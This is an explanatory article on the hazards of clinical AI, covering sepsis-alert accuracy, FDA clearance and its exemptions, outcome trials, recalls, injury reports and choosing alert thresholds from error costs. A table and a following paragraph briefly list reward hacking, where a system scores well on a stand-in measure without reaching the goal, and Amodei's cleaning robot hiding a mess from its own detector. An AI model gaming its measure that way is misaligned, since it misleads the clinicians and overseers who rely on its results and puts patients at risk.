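# Risks of AI in healthcare: distribution shift, black-box decisions and the lack of fail-safes

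## Clinical AI and the ways it can harm patients

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that helps to diagnose patients, estimate their risk of falling ill, or choose and deliver their treatment. Some of it follows rules that experts wrote, but most of the newer software learned its behaviour from the records of earlier patients. As a result, it can do things that rule-writers never managed to program, but it can also make errors that they would not have allowed. It may classify a tumour as harmless, or raise so many false alarms that nurses stop responding to them.

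The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared for sale more than 1,200 AI tools for clinicians, most of them in medical imaging, and 90% of US health systems have adopted some type of imaging AI. These figures come from *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025), the report of a meeting convened by the medical journal *JAMA*. The report adds that the effects on patients' health often go unmeasured, partly because measuring them is hard and partly because nobody requires it.

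### What goes in, what comes out, who acts

The oldest systems follow fixed "if X, then Y" rules. For example, prescribing software checks a new drug order against the patient's allergies and warns of any conflict, and the prescriber decides whether to heed the warning. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) reports that such systems behave predictably and usually reduce clinical error, although they have occasionally introduced hazards of their own. When a regulator withdraws a drug, someone can rewrite the rule.

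Trained classifiers and risk scores have no such rule to rewrite. Developers show a program thousands of past cases with the right answer for each, and the program adjusts itself until its answers match. A classifier typically takes an image, such as a photograph of a mole or a scan of the retina, and produces a label. A risk score takes data such as blood results, pulse and age, and produces a number. A radiologist, dermatologist or ward nurse then acts on the result. Challen (2019) writes in *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence* that experts can point to the evidence behind a rule in the older systems, whereas a trained model's behaviour depends on its training data.

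Language models, which also learn from examples, take in text or speech and produce text. During consultations, the software listens to the conversation and drafts the note and the bill, sometimes with a suggested diagnosis. It also drafts replies to messages that patients send to the clinic. A clinician is supposed to read each draft before it is used. When patients use a chatbot on their own phones, no clinician checks the answer before they act on it. Angus and colleagues describe how the drafting tools have been adopted very rapidly with very little study of their effects on health.

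A closed-loop system removes the human step. For example, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, a program works out a dose, and a pump delivers the insulin. Challen and colleagues still described direct AI control of pumps and ventilators as a future development. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) argued that a system which only makes recommendations has relatively little scope for harm, while one that controls something directly can do damage that people are not always in a position to correct. But recommendations can also cause harm if they aren't checked properly, and on a hospital ward they may get very little checking.

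### A sepsis alert on a ward of 1,000 patients

Sepsis is a runaway response to infection that damages the body's organs. It can kill quickly, and early antibiotics and fluids save lives, so hospitals have good reason to want a warning. The Epic Sepsis Model, a risk score from the American health-records company Epic Systems, is designed to give one. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which uses 66 features of the patient's record and gives every patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When the score passes a threshold set by the hospital, a warning appears on the clinician's screen.

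In a hypothetical ward of 1,000 patients with an alert of this type, 30 have sepsis or are about to develop it. The other 970 are ill with something else, and "well" here means only free of sepsis. This proportion is realistic, since *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found sepsis in 3.3% of 227,091 hospital encounters. The performance figures below are invented.

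| Alert threshold | Septic patients flagged (of 30) | Well patients flagged (of 970) | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 27 | 194 | 90% | 80% | 12% |
| Middle | 24 | 97 | 80% | 90% | 20% |
| High | 18 | 29 | 60% | 97% | 38% |

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom the alert flags, which is 24 of 30 at the middle threshold. Specificity is the share of well patients whom it leaves unflagged, which is 873 of 970 at the same threshold. A nurse who answers an alert wants to know how likely it is that the patient has sepsis, which is the positive predictive value (PPV). At the middle threshold, 24 of the 121 flagged patients have sepsis, so the PPV is 20% and four in five alerts are false, even though the sensitivity and specificity are respectable.

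The system is working properly, but patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by more than thirty to one, so even a small error rate among them produces more false alerts than true ones. If 300 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 240 true alerts and 70 false ones, for a PPV of 77%. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a PPV measured where sepsis is more or less common will apply to its own patients.

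Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To judge the model independently of any threshold, researchers use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the fraction of pairs, each with one septic patient and one well patient, in which the septic patient has the higher score. The 30 septic and 970 well patients form 29,100 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.90, about what the table implies, means that the septic patient scores higher in 26,190 of them. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

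The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not show whether they are too high or too low. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model for ovarian cancer. Dividing every risk it produces by 100 leaves the AUROC unchanged, but even a woman at extreme risk then falls below the level at which surgeons would operate extensively. On the ward, the same division would keep every pair in order but silence the alert completely, leaving 30 septic patients without a warning. Checking calibration would reveal the error. Among patients to whom a calibrated model gives a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 turn out to have the condition, and the risks across the whole ward add up to about 30. Epic's score is not a probability, as Tuttle and colleagues point out, so a score of 40 does not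 mean a 40% risk.

Van Calster and colleagues add that a model's usefulness depends on the consequences of missed cases and false alarms, and that no AUROC value is enough to make a model useful. They want hospitals to choose the decision threshold based on those consequences.

The table counts patients, but a patient who stays for a day receives 96 scores, any of which can set off the alert. Tuttle and colleagues counted both ways and found that the same model looked much worse per score than per patient.

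### Eleven safety issues

Accuracy measures record how often a model errs, but not why it errs or whether anyone will notice in time. Challen and colleagues sorted the reasons a model might err, or its errors might go unnoticed, into eleven issues, grouped by when they expected the relevant technology to reach patients.

| Expected | Issue | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short term | Distribution shift | The patients or machines differ from those in the training data, and errors increase. |
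| Short term | Insensitivity to impact | The model treats all errors as equal, although a missed sepsis can kill and a false alert mostly costs time. |
| Short term | Black-box decisions | Staff cannot follow how the inputs led to the score, so a fault may surface only after long use. |
| Short term | Unsafe failure | The system gives a score although data are missing or the score is little better than a guess. |
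| Medium term | Automation complacency | Staff who have come to trust the system check less. |
| Medium term | Reinforcement of outmoded practice | A model trained on old records keeps recommending what doctors have since abandoned. |
| Medium term | Self-fulfilling prediction | A forecast of a poor outcome leads doctors to withhold curative treatment, and the outcome confirms the forecast. |
| Long term | Negative side effects | An automatic ventilator keeps oxygen levels up today and damages the lungs over time. |
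| Long term | Reward hacking | The system scores well on a stand-in measure without reaching the goal behind it. |
| Long term | Unsafe exploration | A system that learns by trial and error tries dangerous doses on patients. |
| Long term | Unscalable oversight | The system needs more monitoring than anyone can keep up, such as a record of everything a diabetic eats. |

Insensitivity to impact is the easiest of these to underrate, because a system can have this flaw and still score well. On the invented ward, a sepsis alert that never fires classifies 970 of 1,000 patients correctly, while the alert at the middle threshold classifies 897 correctly. A developer who trained for accuracy alone would prefer the one that never fires. Challen and colleagues give a subtler example from a real comparison between dermatologists and a classifier of skin lesions. Both found it hard to tell harmless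 moles from melanoma, but the doctors leaned towards calling doubtful ones malignant, as a patient would want, and this lowered their apparent accuracy.

The long-term group comes from a list of five problems by Amodei and colleagues, who were not writing about medicine. They illustrated the problems with a fictional office-cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because going round it takes longer, covers a mess so that it no longer detects one, or tries a wet mop on an electrical socket. Challen and colleagues applied four of the five to an imagined system for dosing heparin, a drug that prevents clots, and called them "merely theoretical" in medicine at the time. They put the fifth, distribution shift, at the head of the short-term group because it can arise without robots or autonomy, simply from a new scanner. They cite a system for diagnosing eye disease that worked on scans from one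 make of machine but failed on another until its developers added a step to even out the images.

The framework is expert reasoning based on technical papers and a few worked cases, not on a count of injured patients. Its three time horizons do not rank the issues by frequency or severity. It also predates the spread of language models into clinics. Most of it applies to them reasonably well. For example, a doctor can grow complacent about a drafted note as easily as about a score. But a model that writes free text has no single threshold to adjust, and sensitivity and specificity apply only after someone has converted its text into a yes or a no.

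### Four strategies from engineering

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) took four strategies from general safety engineering and described how each could apply to machine learning. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Health Care Safety Context* (Ellahham et al., 2020) later recommended the same four for hospitals.

Varshney thought the strategies were necessary because ordinary training only minimises the average error over the cases in the data. That works if future cases resemble past ones and are so numerous that only the average matters, as when a website chooses which headline to show. Medical diagnosis often meets neither condition, because future patients may differ from those in the data in unknown ways, and a single error can be catastrophic for one person. He defines safety as reducing both the harm that can be estimated in advance and the harm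 whose probability is unknown.

Safe design removes a hazard altogether, as when an airship is filled with a nonflammable gas instead of hydrogen. One hazard for a sepsis model is an input that reflects what doctors already suspect, such as an order for antibiotics. Wong and colleagues name this input among the likely reasons why the first version of Epic's model performed poorly. Leaving it out is safe design, and so is choosing a model simple enough for people to read, because they can then spot inputs that should not be there. According to *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), adding an explanation to a complex model afterwards does not count as safe design, because the explanation is not the rule that produces the prediction.

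Safety reserves are margins, as when an engineer designs a beam to bear more than its expected load. Similarly, a hospital that needs its alert to catch 80% of septic patients might refuse any product that caught less than 90% in testing, and might look at the result on the ward where it performed worst instead of the average across all wards.

A fuse, the standard example of safe fail, breaks the circuit when the current is too high. Software can do the equivalent by abstaining. For example, if a patient's blood results have not come back, the system shows no score and a nurse assesses the patient in person.

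Procedural safeguards are measures outside the software, such as training, posted warnings and audits. A hospital could have a senior nurse review every case of sepsis that the alert missed, and could tell new staff which patient groups were scarce in the training data.

These strategies differ in strength. Safe design can work without any action by people on the ward. Abstention and procedural safeguards create work for people, so they protect patients only as far as those people have the time and skill to do it.

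### How one patient slips through

Suppose a woman with a transplanted kidney is developing sepsis. She takes drugs that suppress her immune system, and these can hold down the fever that would otherwise reveal an infection. The hospitals that supplied the model's training data treated few patients like her, and the model gives her a score of 6.

On the screen, this 6 looks the same whether it is based on thousands of similar patients or none, and because the model is a black box, the nurse cannot see that the score depends mostly on a normal temperature. Letting the model abstain when it is unsure would not necessarily help. Varshney explains that software commonly treats a case as more certain the farther it lies from the line between the two answers. That is reasonable where training cases are plentiful. Where there are hardly any, the line's position depends on the model's assumptions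 and distance from it means almost nothing, so the model can report high confidence about an unfamiliar patient. He recommends always sending cases with rare combinations of features to a person, whatever the apparent confidence.

The nurse is near the end of a shift and has several other patients, and the alert has been reliable for months. Challen and colleagues report from research on automation that people are least likely to catch a system's errors under these conditions. People are reportedly most inclined to accept the machine's answer when it indicates that all is normal. On this ward, 873 of the 879 patients not flagged at the middle threshold are free of sepsis, so a nurse who relies on the absence of an alert is right more than 99% of the time, which encourages that reliance. A low score also puts no warning on the screen, so nobody is prompted to agree or disagree with it.

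Each failure here is ordinary, and the patient might have been saved if the model had been trained on transplant patients, if the system had shown a blank instead of the 6, or if a nurse had had ten spare minutes. Showing a blank is the change that software can make most directly, but Macrae (2019), in *Governing the safety of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a reply to Challen and colleagues, doubts that it is enough. He argues that whether a system fails safely depends on the whole organisation around it. He points to Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected because its data had become uncertain, a kind of abstention, and handed the aircraft to a crew with little experience of recovering manually at high altitude.

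Macrae worries that clinicians will lose skills they no longer use. Challen found limited evidence of this, and thought it more apparent that people who train with automated support never acquire the skills. If Challen is right, newly qualified nurses who have never had to look for sepsis without an alert are the most likely to miss it when the alert fails.

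## What approvals, trials and injury reports show about a product

The FDA clears most medical AI because it resembles something already on sale. Under this route, called 510(k), a manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one. It does not have to run a prospective study, which follows patients forward from the start of the test. Manufacturers must demonstrate safety and effectiveness directly for new types of device with no earlier equivalent, which go through De Novo review, and for the riskiest devices, which need premarket approval. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) counted 691 AI devices that the FDA had let onto the market by 2023, of which 668 came through 510(k), 20 through De Novo review and 3 through premarket approval.

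The summaries that the FDA publishes after these decisions often leave out basic details about testing. In the same count, fewer than half gave the size of the test sample, and the median among those was 300. Of the 691 summaries, 31 described the patients' demographic characteristics and 6 reported a randomised trial. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* (2026) found that 22.8% of bone and joint devices had no reported clinical testing and relied on their similarity to the predicate. For most of the others, the manufacturer had analysed stored data from past patients.

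### A sepsis alert that missed its target

In April 2026 the FDA cleared a sepsis alert from the American company Bayesian Health. MedCity News (2026) described it as the first AI system cleared to monitor patients for sepsis continuously. The predicate, the earlier device it was compared with, was the Sepsis ImmunoScore from the company Prenosis, which gives a single score to a patient whose doctor already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture. Bayesian's alert monitors every adult in the hospital, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis, and uses 115 items from the record, compared with 22 for the ImmunoScore. The FDA (2026) still found the two substantially equivalent, reasoning that both help clinicians judge the risk of sepsis and that the differences raised no new questions about safety.

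The company's evidence came from 7,732 hospital visits at four hospitals. Software first ruled out the visits that were clearly free of sepsis, and doctors reviewed the records of the rest to decide which patients had had it. The company had set a target in advance that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) would be above 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. Specificity met the target, at 89.5%, but sensitivity missed it. The alert caught sepsis in 185 of 233 septic visits, or 79.4%, with an interval from 74.2% to 84.6%. The FDA still cleared the alert, based on its overall performance.

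These results are very close to the middle row of the invented ward table. The alert flagged 185 visits with sepsis and 784 without it, so about one in five flagged patients was septic. When each flag was counted separately, the PPV fell to 11.7%. The sensitivity of 79.4% does not show how often the alert gave staff advance warning, because a flag counted as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after the onset of sepsis.

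A buyer can infer from this clearance that the software passed tests of its code, security and usability, and that it caught about four in five septic patients at four American hospitals. It may not perform as well on another ward. The company had not validated the alert on children, on maternity wards or on patients who had left surgery less than 90 minutes before. It reported no significant differences by race, gender, age or ethnicity, but with only 233 septic visits split among those groups, the study could easily have missed one. The study also compared flags with diagnoses, so it did not establish whether anyone survived because of a flag.

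### Software that the FDA does not review

MedCity News reports that vendors have long supplied many sepsis tools to hospitals as general decision-support software, without FDA review. If Bayesian's clearance was the first for continuous monitoring, Epic's model was one of these unreviewed tools.

The exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), written on the FDA's behalf, explains the four conditions the software has to meet. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing. It must work with accepted kinds of medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines. It must make recommendations to a health professional without directing the decision. And it must let that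 professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

In January 2026 the FDA revised its reading of these conditions. Under the 2022 version, software had to offer more than one option to stay outside regulation, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The policy also covers some risk scores. Gonzalez and Newberger point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the agency made the changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual for revisions of this size. The FDA commissioner presented the changes as a way to cut unnecessary regulation.

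The examples that Faruq and Deoras gave show how small a change can move a product across the line.

| The FDA does not intend to enforce the rules | The FDA keeps the product under review | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts them for the next 24 hours | The clinician has too little time to check |
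| Sends patients with chronic back pain to a surgeon or to gentler care | Does the same for back pain after an accident | The decision may be urgent |
| Suggests an antibiotic from symptoms and history | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | The software analyses a signal |
| Summarises what a radiologist found in an image | Reads the image itself | The software analyses an image |

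A sepsis alarm belongs in the middle column, where Faruq and Deoras listed it by name. It gives a specific diagnostic output when staff have little time to look at anything else. The FDA is worried about automation bias, a term it uses for both following a machine's bad advice and failing to act because the machine gave no prompt. Cooley, a law firm that advises companies on such rules, objects that the agency supports this concern with only one article, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004, and that doctors make urgent decisions all the time. One article is thin support, but the automation research that Challen and colleagues drew on also supports the FDA's concern, and a doctor who is used to urgent decisions still doesn't have time to inspect 115 inputs.

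### Changes after clearance, and the rules in Europe

A model can change after the FDA clears it. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) invites manufacturers to include a plan in their original application that describes future changes, how they will develop, test and introduce them, and the likely effects. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, although Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some modifications still require a new application. This helps patients, because a manufacturer that has to reapply for every correction may leave a known fault in place. However, the version used on a ward may no longer match the one described in the published summary.

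In the European Union, a medical device needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. An independent organisation called a notified body must first assess most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The AI Act of 2024 classes devices that need this assessment as high-risk and adds duties such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Those duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but the EU has postponed them, so vendors selling to hospitals do not yet have to meet them. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, applies separate device rules and accepts the CE mark for most products.

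None of this shows whether the products improve patients' health. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked at the main regulatory frameworks and concluded that none yet requires registered, prospective trials that show better outcomes across different hospitals and groups of patients. They add that developers often use FDA clearance to enter other markets, including countries that lack the means to test the products themselves.

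### The trials behind 1,357 devices

Regulators could reasonably leave outcomes to later research if manufacturers then did that research. To check how often this happens, Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for public evidence on each of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared or approved | 1,357 | 100% |
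| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Results in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on outcomes that matter to patients | 3 | 0.2% |

The last row covers trials whose main measure was something like death, serious illness, readmission or quality of life. Of the 34 trials, 28 instead measured diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for such outcomes, and 3 measured working processes. About three-quarters enrolled fewer than 500 people, only 9 reported results for any subgroup, and industry sponsored 32. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but 3 of the trials.

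These counts depend on how the reviewers searched. A program collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summaries, and the reviewers checked them by hand before searching PubMed for linked papers. A separate automated search paired the names of devices and manufacturers with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". The summaries would omit trials that began after clearance and university trials that the manufacturer never mentioned. Some summaries were not accessible in full. The reviewers did not search systematically for unregistered studies, and they acknowledge that companies may hold unpublished results. They describe all 34 trials as prospective in the abstract but list 4 as retrospective in the detailed table.

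The count of three is therefore probably too low, but even if the search found only one in ten of the devices with outcome evidence, the true number would be about 30, or 2% of the total. The review had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether AI devices are any worse than other medical devices in this respect. Without a published trial, a hospital cannot check whether a device is safe, though the lack of one does not mean that the device is unsafe or that the FDA overlooked something.

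Abulibdeh and colleagues blame the incentives. Insurers pay for cleared devices whatever the evidence on outcomes, investors reward clearance, and by the time a trial ends the manufacturer may have replaced the version it tested. The predicate system makes this worse, because a device cleared for its similarity to an earlier one can itself become the predicate for the next. They propose a test on varied stored data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and a trial of at least 2,000 afterwards. If 3% of patients had sepsis, a 2,000-patient trial of a sepsis alert would include only about 60 septic patients, far too few to detect a realistic difference in deaths.

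### Where AI has improved care

The Swedish MASAI trial in breast screening shows that large trials of medical AI are possible. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported on 105,915 women randomly assigned to one of two ways of reading mammograms. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot suspicious areas.

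The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds because screening missed them or they were not yet visible. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) reported this as a 12% reduction, which matches the two rates, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial was designed to rule out a rise of 20% or more, and it did. The gain in sensitivity was clearer. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, and radiologists had less reading to do with AI.

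The Swedish trial is strong evidence for one product in one setting. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the software as Transpara, version 1.7.0, from ScreenPoint Medical. The last woman joined in December 2022 and the results came out in January 2026, so a clinic buying now may well receive a later version. The software would also change practice differently in a clinic where one radiologist reads each mammogram than it did in Sweden. The trial has not shown that using the software reduces deaths.

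For sepsis the results are harder to interpret. The best-known figures come from a study of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) across more than 590,000 patient encounters. When clinicians acted on its alert within three hours, deaths in hospital were 3.3 percentage points lower than when they did not. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025) treats this as rare prospective evidence that an alert can improve outcomes. The later review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) rightly rated the study at serious risk of bias. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, and the groups differed in how quickly staff responded. Staff probably respond faster when a patient is obviously infected or when the shift has enough nurses, and both of these affect survival by themselves. The review also describes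 a second study, which compared deaths before and after a hospital introduced a different alert and found a relative reduction of 17% after adjusting for patient mix and longer-term trends.

Randomised trials avoid the problem of who responds, but their results differ. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026) lists one in which sepsis monitoring led to shorter stays and fewer deaths, and another that found no material effect on the sepsis outcomes it measured. In a Thai trial described in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025), 68% of septic patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival when staff had the alert, against about 60% with usual care. Faster antibiotics may plausibly improve survival, but speed of treatment is a process measure, and an alert can also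 speed up treatment for people who turn out not to need it.

Still, a hospital that waits for perfect evidence also harms patients. On MASAI's figures, out of every 1,000 women with breast cancer, screening with AI would find the disease in about 67 more than standard screening would. If a health service withheld the software until someone had proved that it reduces deaths, those women would be diagnosed later. The gain in MASAI was in invasive cancers, not the earliest, non-invasive ones, which weakens the objection that some of the extra cancers would never have caused trouble. With sepsis, delay matters within hours, since survival falls by up to 8% for each hour without treatment, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* (2026).

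But the argument depends on an estimate of the benefit, and nobody has published one for most of the 1,357 devices. It supports using a product that has done well in a trial, but gives little reason to use an untested product for the same disease. A hospital that is unsure can turn on an alert in one ward at a time, in random order, and compare the wards that have it with those still waiting. Some patients get any benefit immediately, and the hospital finds out whether the alert helps.

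### Recalls

Recalls are the most orderly public record of what has gone wrong. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of the devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls, and delays or loss of function for 44. When the study ended, 108 of the recalls were still unresolved.

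Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, which the researchers describe as about double the figure for 510(k) devices in general. The 43% is a share of recalls, not of devices, and 96.6% of the devices had no recall in their first year. Recalled devices averaged three recalls each. A recall does not mean that anyone was injured. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the numbers.

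Lee and colleagues also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation. A later study makes this a less certain warning sign for buyers. Ren, Fraser and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, of which manufacturers recalled 43, and estimated that missing information about clinical studies raised the risk of recall by 39%. The range around that estimate runs from a 16% reduction to a risk three and a half times as high. They still conclude that the two are associated, but with so few recalls the data are also consistent with no effect. A device with no recorded recall may still have had problems, because Lee and colleagues left out software updates not labelled as recalls and had little follow-up on devices cleared after 2022.

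### The TruDi reports

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 Acclarent, which sold the system and was then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that the software would use a machine-learning algorithm. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the system's roughly three years on the market before the change, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and harm since. According to these reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, most of them allegedly after the system misinformed surgeons about the position of their instruments. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after injury to a major artery, and both have sued, alleging that the AI contributed.

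Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, denies this. It says the reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence connects the system or its AI with any injury. Acclarent has denied the allegations in both lawsuits, and says in court filings that it only distributed the system and did not design or manufacture it. The lawsuits were ongoing when Reuters published its report, and Reuters could not independently verify the allegations.

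Nobody has published the number of operations, so the jump from 8 reports to 100 does not show whether the rate of reports rose after the software change. Two invented examples show why. If surgeons used the older version in 10,000 operations and the newer one in 125,000, both versions produced 0.8 reports per 1,000 operations. If they used each version in 10,000 operations, the rate rose more than twelvefold.

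Reporting habits can also change. A surgeon who knows that a device contains AI may suspect the software where she would once have blamed a difficult operation, and news of a lawsuit can prompt people to report old incidents. The FDA does not verify reports before filing them. They may be incomplete, and they are not meant to establish what caused an accident. To find the cause of an accident involving TruDi, an investigator would need the system's log from the operation, the scans, and some way to tell whether the display was wrong or the surgeon misread it. The report form has no field for an error by the model, so such an error may be recorded as a malfunction, incorrect use, or a complication of surgery.

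Many errors are never reported. If the transplant patient with a sepsis score of 6 had died, her doctors would have recorded a death from sepsis in a woman with a weak immune system. Nobody would have had much reason to suspect the alert, since it never went off. A surgical tool that points to the wrong place is far more likely to be reported than a risk score that stays low, so an absence of reports is weaker evidence of safety for a sepsis alert than it would be for TruDi.

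Injury reports are still useful for prompting investigations. Ren and colleagues found that devices flagged by a tool that monitors products after sale were about four times as likely to be recalled later, although the estimate was very imprecise.

### Questions to put to a vendor

A hospital has most influence before it signs the contract. The public record leaves gaps that the vendor can often fill, and these questions are worth asking in writing:

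- Has a regulator reviewed this exact function, and by which route? A vendor that claims an exemption for a sepsis alarm should explain why the FDA's own example does not apply.
- What was the predicate, and how does this product differ from it?
- Which version did you test, which one will we receive, and what may you change under an agreed plan without telling us?
- How many patients with the condition were in the test, at how many hospitals, and whom did you leave out?
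- What targets did you set in advance, and did the product miss any of them?
- What are the sensitivity and PPV per patient and per alert, and how long before a doctor's diagnosis did the correct alerts appear?
- Has anyone compared patients treated with and without the product? Who paid for the study, did chance decide who was in which group, and are there results that you have not published?
- How many recalls, complaints and injury reports have there been for each version, and how many patients has each version been used on?

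## Setting an alert threshold by the cost of each error

In *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017) compared a neural network with dermatologists, who tended to call doubtful moles malignant. A false alarm leads to a biopsy and some anxious days, while a missed melanoma can kill. Challen and colleagues noted that the doctors did not over-diagnose relatively benign conditions in the same way. Their caution therefore looks deliberate, and a classifier trained only for accuracy does not learn it.

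Suppose 100 doubtful moles include 10 melanomas that nobody can identify by looking. A classifier that calls all 100 harmless is right 90 times but misses 10 cancers, while a dermatologist who sends all 100 for biopsy is right 10 times and misses none. If a missed melanoma is as bad as 30 unnecessary biopsies, the classifier's errors do as much harm as 300 unnecessary biopsies and the dermatologist's do as much as 90. The classifier is still far more accurate, which is why Challen and colleagues consider comparisons based on accuracy flawed. They want developers to train models on how harmful each type of error is, as well as on the right answers.

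### From costs to a threshold

The same reasoning gives a rule for when a system should alert. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alert and C_FN the cost of a missed case, each measured against the right decision for that patient. For a patient whose risk of sepsis is r, an alert is false with probability 1 − r, so alerting has an expected cost of (1 − r) × C_FP. Staying silent has an expected cost of r × C_FN. Alerting is the cheaper choice when r × C_FN is larger than (1 − r) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

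r > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the threshold risk, p. It depends only on how many times as bad one error is as the other, so nobody has to put a monetary value on a death. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives an example in which a missed case is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, which makes p 1/20, or 5%. If the two errors are equally bad, p is 50%. Training a model for accuracy implicitly treats them as equally bad, and on a ward where 3% of patients have sepsis, very few patients will ever reach a risk of 50%.

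People often find it easier to name a threshold than to say how much worse one error is than the other. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A hospital can similarly ask its doctors and nurses how likely sepsis would have to be before they wanted blood cultures taken. The answer should depend on what an alert sets off. The threshold can be low if an alert only sends a nurse to the bedside for two minutes, because a false alert then wastes little time. It should be higher if the alert starts a course of antibiotics, and a hospital could reasonably use a separate threshold for each response.

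On the invented ward of 1,000 patients, moving from the high threshold to the middle one catches 6 more septic patients and adds 68 false alerts, or about 11 false alerts for each extra case caught. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches 3 more and adds 97 false alerts, or about 32 for each extra case. A hospital that considers a missed case as bad as 19 false alerts should therefore choose the middle threshold. It should choose the low threshold if it considers a missed case as bad as 50 false alerts, and the high threshold if it considers one as bad as only 5.

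The rule needs real probabilities, and many models do not produce them. Challen and colleagues explain that developers often rebalance the training data so that sick and well patients are about equally common, because models learn better that way. Without a later correction, such a model over-diagnoses the rare condition. On a ward where 3% of patients have sepsis, a patient whose findings are equally common in the sick and the well has a 3% risk, but the model would put it at 50%. Epic's score is not a probability either, so a hospital that chooses a threshold risk of 5% has to use past patients' records to find the score at which about 5% of them went on to develop sepsis.

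### Net benefit, worked for Epic's model

Vickers and Elkin turned this rule into a measure of a whole model in 2006, as *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* recounts. They called it net benefit:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Here TP is the number of true alerts, FP the number of false ones and n the number of patients. The last term, p/(1 − p), equals C_FP divided by C_FN, so it converts false alerts into the equivalent number of missed cases. A net benefit of 10 per 1,000 patients is equivalent to finding 10 septic patients with no false alerts. A model's net benefit is compared with that of two policies that need no software, alerting on nobody, which scores zero, and alerting on everybody, which finds every case but also raises every possible false alert.

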